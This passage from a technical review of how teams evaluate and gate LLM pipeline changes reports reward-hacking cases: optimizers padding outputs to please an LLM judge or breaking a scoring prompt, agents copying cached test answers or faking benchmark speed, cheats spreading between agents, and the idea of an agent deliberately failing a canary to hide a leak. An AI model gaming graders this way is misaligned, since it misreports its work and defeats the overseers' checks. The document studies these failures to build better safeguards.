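| Parallel sampling | 82.0 | 82.0 |

The 12-point gap between harness search and parallel sampling overstates the difference, because the 82.0% figure counts the best of five attempts, selected using the tests. In the second column, where every method is scored on its best attempt, harness search is only 3 points behind. Even so, five tries with the original harness did at least as well as a search for a better one.

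Parallel sampling is a useful comparison for researchers, but it often isn't an option for a product team because it needs a test for the specific task being solved. The detector, for example, will never have a gold label for a live conversation. When Wang and colleagues removed the unit tests and had the model choose among its own attempts, parallel sampling scored 72.3%. Harness search scored 67.4%, slightly below the original harness's 68.2%.

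A product team mainly needs to know whether a better harness helps on new tasks. Wang and colleagues ran the search on 45 tasks, chose the winner on ten others and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score on those 34 was 63.2% both before and after the search. One model gained 1.2 points, one didn't change and one lost 1.4. They interpret this as severe overfitting, but the search had gained only about 2 points on its own tasks, so there was little improvement to lose on new ones. Ten tasks are also too few to choose a winner reliably. They also offer the simpler explanation that a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks these models can solve.

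Harness search did help with long games. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out each game's rules by playing. On the 25 public games, agents that revised their harness during play scored about 80% higher than agents that kept refining their play with a fixed harness. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3 to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. On five games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the average improvement was 11%. The agents wrote their own tools, such as one to compare successive frames of a game. Each harness was deliberately adapted to the one game it was tested on, so the results don't show that any of them would help with another game.

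Other studies did find gains on new tasks. *Raven* (2026) reports that harnesses improved by search scored higher on held-out tasks from all seven benchmarks, using Qwen3.6-27B. Huang and colleagues' gains, described earlier, were also on new tasks. Both studies had more room for improvement, because *Raven* used a smaller model and Huang and colleagues started from a bare harness. A team can't tell in advance whether its gains will carry over to new tasks, so it needs a held-out set.

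### Outputs that please the grader

The best-documented cases of optimizers exploiting graders come from Wahi, who ran automated prompt searches in production for several months, mostly on contract review. In one search, a judge checked whether the system's explanations of faults in a contract matched those of human reviewers. The optimizer added an instruction to open every explanation with a stock passage full of the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no better at finding faults.

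A search can also exploit ordinary code. An optimizer was rewriting the prompt of a judge that rated software from 1 to 5, and it replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the software that read them silently recorded a 3 each time. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the search promoted the broken prompt.

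In a third case, agents with access to files found cached results from earlier tests and copied the expected answers. They passed all 47 cases in a contract suite. The same system passed 68.1% when it ran in a sealed environment without tools.

Wahi's test suites were small, and all the models came from one family. Serious failures were also uncommon. In about 50 rounds of optimization, the automatic checks blocked or reversed 13 changes, six of them for ordinary drops in the score. But the differences are large enough to matter to any team with a similar setup.

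Flattery cannot raise the risk detector's score, because its grader only compares a flag with a label. The chatbot's scores are easier to inflate, because an LLM judge grades its replies. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and long-windedness among the known ways to exploit such judges.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how exploitation of the grader grows during training. They trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger models that had no influence on the training then checked the same answers. Early in training, all three rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o mini had newly marked as met in the medical answers. By the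 end, all three rejected 65%.

Many of the weak judge's errors were simple. It often gave credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements, and it sometimes accepted an answer that was merely on the right topic. A stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake about one-seventh as often, and the share of its credits that were rejected did not rise during training. Reinforcement learning takes many more steps than a prompt search, so a prompt search may exploit a judge less thoroughly. The experiment still suggests that saving money on the judge is unwise when a system will be optimized against it.

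### A second grader that the search never sees

Mahmoud and colleagues' panel is a hidden grader. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a cheaper version with two judges. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses to a separate set of questions. A growing gap between their scores is the warning sign, while a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter.

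A hidden grader can also confirm that a gain is real. The judges in Lumer and colleagues' search came from the same company as the agent, so they might have favoured it. On 12 held-out tasks, the gain was 0.129 under a judge from another company and 0.069 under the original judges. The sample is tiny, but it gives no sign that the gain depended on the preferences of one family of judges.

A hidden grader fails when it uses the same mistaken standard as the visible one. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of three models compare the model trained with the stronger judge to the original model. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when it had the list of criteria, but preferred the original's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also much longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the weight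 in the criteria went to including something, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content.

A checklist for the chatbot's replies could easily have the same flaw. If it gave points for mentioning a helpline, acknowledging the user's feelings and suggesting a trusted person to talk to, the optimizer would learn to produce long replies that do all three for everyone. Clinicians could catch this by reading a few dozen pairs of old and new replies in random order, without the checklist, and choosing the better reply in each pair. The team should do this after the search, because the clinicians' judgments would no longer be an independent check if the search used them to choose candidates.

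### Cheats that spread between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when agents can see each other's work. Each agent received a programming problem with one visible test whose expected answer was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions allowed the agent to stop and report a problem, but forbade writing code to fit particular tests. An agent counted as cheating if it broke that rule to pass the faulty test.

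When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of this increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents who later saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

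An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated, perhaps partly because the record showed them a method that worked. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the rate was 70% among agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those who hadn't. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

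Most of these figures come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. All the OpenAI models tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The choice of model may therefore matter as much as the design of the record.

Vaid's agents were solving problems rather than optimizing a pipeline, but agents that search for better harnesses also read earlier candidates and their scores, so later candidates could copy an exploit that scored well. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. A wrong gold label can have the same effect as the faulty test. In one of Wahi's searches, a contract without required tax clauses was wrongly labeled compliant, and the optimizer deleted the correct tax rules from the prompt to match the label.

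### Reading the prompt and checking perfect scores

A prompt is easier to inspect than a model's weights. A person reading Lumer and colleagues' winning prompt would have found the answer key at once, and the stock passage that raised the pass rate to 80.0% would also have looked odd. Wahi suggests asking whether each new rule would still be correct if someone replaced every case in the gold set. "Flag several preparations for absence" passes this test, while "flag users who ask how to close a bank account" probably doesn't. The team can delete any passage that still looks suspicious and score the prompt again.

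But reading a prompt doesn't reveal everything it will do. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a small change in wording can have a large effect on behaviour. In the production searches, an LLM reviewer approved six changes that then lowered the score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The optimizer could also revise a rejected change up to three times after seeing the reviewer's objections, so some approved changes may have improved only at passing review.

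A perfect score on a difficult set deserves investigation. Wahi's team discovered the copied answers because one of the 47 contract cases was faulty. It required the system to flag a full stop as a serious violation, which no honest reading of the contract would support, so the agents could only have scored 100% by seeing the answers. Wahi now plants impossible cases like this one and calls them canaries.

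Canaries are less reliable when the answer is only yes or no. If the team labelled a recipe conversation as positive, a pipeline with a 5% false alarm rate might flag it by accident. With three canaries, the chance of flagging all of them by accident is about one in 8,000 if the false alarms are independent. The team should leave canaries out of the reported score, because three extra "positives" that the pipeline correctly doesn't flag would lower its recall from 92.5% to 86%. Canaries also belong only in sets whose labels the optimizer can't see, because it would otherwise fit the pipeline to the wrong labels.

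A canary can detect leaked answers but not outputs tailored to please the judge, and an agent that recognised the canary could answer it wrong on purpose to hide a leak. Keeping the answers out of the agent's reach is safer. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), the reference answers and grading tests enter the agent's environment only after the agent has finished. The detector team can do much the same by storing the held-out labels where neither the pipeline nor the optimizer can read them.

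## Where the bar is set and whether passing it predicts performance in use

Even if the optimizer can't access the held-out labels, the team still needs a reason to require 90% recall rather than 80% or 95%. They can base the threshold on the consequences of errors, how well people do on the same examples, an earlier version's score, or convention. These lead to very different numbers for the risk detector.

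### A bar from the costs of errors

Suppose the company decides that missing one at-risk user is as bad as showing 20 needless helpline banners. The incumbent catches 80% of positives and wrongly flags 5% of negatives. In 10,000 live conversations, 100 of them positive, it misses 20 users and raises 495 false alarms. If each false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, the total is 20 × 20 + 495 = 895.

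A candidate with recall R and false positive rate F is an improvement if its total is lower:

100 × (1 − R) × 20 + 9,900 × F < 895, or R > 0.80 + 4.95 × (F − 0.05).

The recall a candidate needs therefore depends on its false positive rate. A candidate with the incumbent's false positive rate needs a recall above 80%. If the company will tolerate a rate of up to 7%, a candidate at that limit needs a recall of 89.9%. A gate that requires at least 90% recall and at most 7% false positives would then admit only improvements, provided the measured rates are the true ones. It would also block some improvements, such as a candidate with 85% recall and 5% false positives, whose total of 795 is better than the incumbent's.

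The bar is sensitive to the stated costs and to how common positives are. This table gives the recall needed at a false positive rate of 7%:

| One miss is as bad as | If 1% of live conversations are positive | If 0.5% are positive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | 99.8% | Impossible |
| 20 false alarms | 89.9% | 99.9% |
| 50 false alarms | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| 100 false alarms | 82.0% | 84.0% |

The required gain in recall falls as misses get worse, because a company that cares more about misses will accept extra false alarms for a smaller gain. If a false alarm frightens a user's friend, a miss might be only five times as bad as a false alarm. No gain in recall could then justify raising the false positive rate from 5% to 7%.

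Few people can say offhand how bad a missed case is. It is easier to ask the clinicians whether they would accept 198 more needless banners to reach ten more at-risk users, which is the choice between the incumbent and a candidate at the limit. If they would, they think a miss is at least about 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Human performance as the bar

The second clinician relabelled the detector's held-out set and marked 30 of the first clinician's 40 positives as positive. Measured against the first clinician's labels, the second clinician's recall is 75% and the pipeline's is 92.5%. This comparison favours the pipeline because the team tuned it on labels that follow the first clinician's habits. It also doesn't justify a 75% bar. No clinician reads the live conversations, so a clinician isn't the alternative to the pipeline.

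Human performance is a more natural standard when a model takes over work that people were doing. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes such a case at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. Every day the company estimates what share of views went to content that breaks a given policy, using an LLM to label the sampled content. It launches the metric for a policy only if the LLM does well enough on a gold set labelled by policy experts and the LLM's estimates and decisions are close enough to a majority vote of three human reviewers. The system has run for over a year. The tolerances vary by policy, and Pinterest has not published them.

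Whether an LLM comes close to human performance depends on how many humans it is compared with. On F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, a majority vote of three LLM verdicts scored 1.8 and 0.6 points below a single trained reviewer in two policy areas. A vote of three human reviewers scored 3.4 and 2.7 points above the single reviewer. With a tolerance of two points, the LLM vote would pass against one reviewer but fail against three. The choice of model mattered even more. In one policy area, individual models' recall ranged from 14 points below the single reviewer's to 4 points above.

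How much error is acceptable also depends on what the labels are for. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of the measured violations are false. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their prompts mainly to reduce false positives, and correct the estimated violation rate once the labeller's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of it.

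The detector's 5% false positive rate may be fine for showing a banner, but it is too high for estimating how many users are at risk. The pipeline flags 5.9% of live conversations when only 1% are positive. By Pinterest's rule of thumb, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% before the company could report the flagged share without a correction.

### A bar relative to an earlier version

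*INFERENCEBENCH* (2026) gives AI agents two hours and one GPU to make a language model run faster. An agent could cheat by making the model worse, so the finished server must keep at least 95% of the original model's accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions.

The benchmark's developers rescored their 180 runs with the bar at eight settings from 60% to 97%. At every setting up to 95%, 117 runs passed, and at 97%, 116 passed. No agent's rank moved by more than one place. Almost any bar would have separated the good runs from the bad ones, because agents left the server either about as accurate as the original or with much bigger problems.

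The detector's candidates are likely to be much closer to the bar. With 40 positives, requiring 37 catches instead of 36 raises the chance of blocking a version with 92% true recall from 21% to 40%. The team could rescore earlier candidates at several bars, without new labels, to see how many of its decisions depend on exactly where the bar is set.

A relative bar is weak if the version it refers to performs poorly. In one run, the original model got 128 of the 500 questions right, so 122 was enough to pass, or about 24% on questions where guessing would give 10%. The server that scored exactly 122 had faked its speed, reporting 118 million tokens per second. A separate check, in which an LLM judge inspects each run for cheating, removed the server from the results.

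Small permitted losses can also add up. *InferenceBench* always compares with the same original, but a product team might compare each release with the last one. If every release may lose 5% of its predecessor's recall, a detector that starts at 90% recall could fall to 54% after ten releases while passing every comparison, unless the team also sets an absolute minimum.

Naik, Dintakurthi and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML*, also compare new versions with the incumbent. Their gate is for systems that help banks investigate fraud and money laundering, where there may be no single right way to write a case summary. They prefer to have LLM judges compare the new summary with the incumbent's, because absolute scores are harder to give for such tasks. The gate has six stages:

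1. Investigators settle the reference answers.
2. Code checks the format and the compliance rules.
3. Standard metrics compare outputs with the references.
4. Several LLM judges score the outputs against a rubric that investigators wrote.
5. The team promotes the new version or rolls it back.
6. The team monitors the new version on live traffic.

When judges disagree or have low confidence, a person reviews the case and adds it to the next gold set. But Naik and colleagues give no pass marks and don't report what the gate has passed or blocked. Their main results are about serving speed, and one of their few quality figures, a recall of about 85%, comes from four samples. The design is a useful checklist, but there is no evidence yet that it leads to good release decisions.

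### Bars from early results and convention

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* more fully documents its release gate for a marketing-analytics assistant that had not yet launched to outside users. The assistant's developer, Maiorano, set five thresholds, mostly based on what the system did in earlier internal sessions, and ran the gate 38 times over four weeks.

| Measure | Bar | Reason | Worst result in 38 runs |
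|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | At least 80% | 12 to 15 points below earlier results | 91.5% |
| Context kept across research questions | At least 90% | Users notice lost context and can't easily recover it | 100% |
| Response time, 95th percentile | Under 15 seconds | Testers gave up after longer waits | 14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | Near-zero tolerance, with room for borderline cases | 96% |
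| Answers with evidence, where needed | At least 80% | Users expect sources for four claims in five | 50% |

A build that misses any bar goes to engineers for review, and one that scores below 70% of a bar is rolled back automatically. Of 38 runs, the first two were rolled back because of their scores on the evidence measure, and the other 36 passed. Without the evidence bar, all 38 would have passed. Removing the safety bar or raising the task bar to 90% would not have changed any result. These results support having a bar on evidence, but they give little indication of whether the other four are set at the right level.

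Maiorano also had two people judge 60 individual responses without seeing the gate's verdicts. The system's automatic checks had passed 40 of these and failed 20. The two people agreed with each other 83% of the time, but with the checks only 67% and 63% of the time, for kappas of 0.17 and 0.00. The agreement figures imply the following counts:

| | Accepted, of the 40 that passed | Accepted, of the 20 that failed |
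|---|---|---|
| First person | 34 | 14 |
| Second person | 36 | 18 |

The second person accepted 90% of both the responses that passed the automatic check and those that failed it, so the automatic verdict did not predict that person's judgment. This is less serious than it sounds, because a reader could not see the reasons for the 20 failures in the text. Sixteen were for slow responses and four were for problems such as sending the question to the wrong part of the system. It is more worrying that an LLM judge rejected nine of the 40 responses that had passed, for faults such as cut-off answers and invented product features. An 80% task-success bar means less if the check used to measure it misses such faults.

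Many teams have no early results and start from round numbers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) proposes a minimum set of tests for LLM applications, including at least 100 examples for an early-stage system and, for systems that search documents, a target of finding about 80% of the relevant documents in the top five results. Commey calls such figures starting points, because the right level depends on the risks of the domain, the amount of traffic and the failures seen in live use. The paper's experiments don't validate them. To adjust a bar, a team should measure its current system and trace what each kind of failure leads to, such as whether a missed document results in an invented answer. Setting a higher bar for medical advice is sensible, but the 95% or more that Commey suggests is also a round number.

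### What an average hides

Commey's experiment shows how a single bar on an overall score can let a serious loss through. It tested plausible improvements to the prompts of two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on three kinds of task with 30 cases each. These are the numbers of cases that Qwen passed:

| Task | Original prompt | Generic rules added | Full "improved" system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
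| Extracting data in a strict format | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Answering from documents, with citations | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Following precise instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Total out of 90 | 50 | 48 | 65 |

The full prompt raised the total from 56% to 72%, so a gate that required only an overall improvement would have approved it, even though the document score fell from 87% to 53%. Adding only the generic rules barely changed the total but lowered the document score by 17 cases, far more than chance would explain. The same rules raised Llama's document score from 19 to 22, so a team can't assume that a prompt change that helps one model will help another.

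The cases came from templates, and the document checks tested only for citation marks and expected words. A better original prompt might have reduced the large gain on data extraction. But the 26 to 9 result is enough to show that a generic improvement can hurt performance, which is all the experiment needs to show.

A high average over single tries can also hide unreliability on individual questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four related prompts. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but they averaged 86% (range 80.5% to 92.4%) when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Weaker models had much larger gaps. One nearly always got a right answer within four tries but was consistently right on only 19% of families.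 The prompts were chosen so that a failure would be surprising, and most of the wrong answers came from reading images, so the gap could be smaller in a text-only product.

A score of 97% can mean that a system always fails on 3% of questions, or that it fails 3% of the time on every question. Someone who asks the same question four times has a 97% chance of getting four right answers in the first case, but only 89% in the second. If they ask it 20 times, the chances that every answer is right are 97% and 54%.

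For the detector, the two patterns also need different fixes. If the misses are random, the team could run the pipeline twice and flag a conversation when either run does. Recall would rise from 92.5% to 99.4%, but the false positive rate would nearly double, from 5% to 9.75%. If the pipeline misses the same three conversations every time, a second run won't catch them, and users with similar conversations will never see a banner. Running each of the 40 positives five times would show which pattern it is, and needs no new labels.

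### The case for deciding in live use

All of these thresholds apply to a proxy for the outcome the company wants. The clinicians' labels record who may be at risk, but the company wants those users to get help. A pipeline could match every label and still show its banner too late or where nobody looks. An A/B test measures the real outcome by randomly assigning each user to the old or new version, so any difference in results comes from the version or from chance. The test also covers new slang, new kinds of user and faults in the surrounding software, which a gold set may not include.

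This is convincing for products that produce results quickly and often. If a support assistant resolves 70% of requests, about 33,000 requests per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point improvement. A busy service could collect that many in days without paying for labels.

Even Commey, who designs offline tests, says production metrics ultimately "serve as ground truth" for whether those tests reflect real quality. The recommended procedure is a canary release, in which the team sends 5% to 10% of traffic to the new version for 24 to 48 hours. The team watches response times, errors and user feedback, and reverts if they get worse.

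The weakness of this procedure is clearest on the detector. If the service handles 10,000 conversations a day, a 5% canary over 48 hours covers 1,000 conversations with about ten at-risk users. A version that catches 80% of them would miss two, and one that catches 90% would miss one. The team expects about 59 flags, so it could quickly notice a jump in false alarms that raised the count to 100, far outside the normal variation. But if recall fell from 92.5% to 60%, the expected count would drop only from 59 to 56.

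User feedback can't replace labels. Dobi and colleagues found that their measured rates of violating content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is why Pinterest labels a random sample of what people see. A company that wants live evidence about rare failures needs labels for live conversations and must decide, as with a gold set, who labels them, how to sample them and how many it needs. Live tests are also too slow to score the hundreds of candidates in a prompt search, and they expose real users to harm from the bad ones.

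Husain and Shankar use a fixed set to catch old failures and live samples to estimate current rates, so they accept much of the case for live evidence but keep the gate. A shadow test can also combine the gate with live evidence. The candidate runs on live conversations but its output has no effect, and clinicians read only the conversations on which it disagrees with the incumbent. This works well for the detector because its flags don't change what the user has already written. It works less well for the chatbot because a user's next message depends on the reply, and users never see the shadow reply.

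### How well offline scores predict live results

OpenAI's two comparisons, described earlier, suggest that offline tests predict the direction of a change better than its size. The random samples of real conversations that Williams and colleagues used predicted direction reliably but exact rates much less reliably.

The gap between improvement on a test set and improvement in live use can be larger than it looks. In OpenAI's report on sensitive conversations, undesired replies involving emotional reliance fell by 94% on the hard test set and 80% in live traffic. That left 6% of the undesired replies on the test and 20% in live use, more than three times the share.

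Maiorano reports that no build that passed the gate led to a rollback in a later run. The later verdicts came from the same gate and the system had no outside users, so this result isn't evidence about live use.

Passing also predicts little if the version that goes live differs from the one that did well in testing. In *INFERENCEBENCH*, agents occasionally measured a fast, valid server and then left a broken one running. The best servers Claude Opus 4.6 found were on average 7.8 times as fast as the original, but the ones it left running averaged only 3.9 times, with failed runs counted as no improvement. Across all agents, 18 of the 180 final servers could not complete the final test. The detector team should therefore run the held-out set through the exact build it will deploy, with the same model version, settings and limit on how many messages the model sees.

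The team can then check the prediction with a shadow test on live conversations. Suppose the candidate's recall is 10 points above the incumbent's on the held-out set. In 50,000 live conversations, about 500 of them positive, the candidate should catch about 50 more at-risk users than the incumbent, with a standard error of about 8 if the versions disagree as often as they did on the held-out positives. Clinicians can measure the difference by reading only the conversations on which the versions disagree. A net gain of 45 would mean that the held-out score was a good guide, while a gain of 10 would mean that much of the improvement did not carry over to live use, even though the candidate passed the gate.
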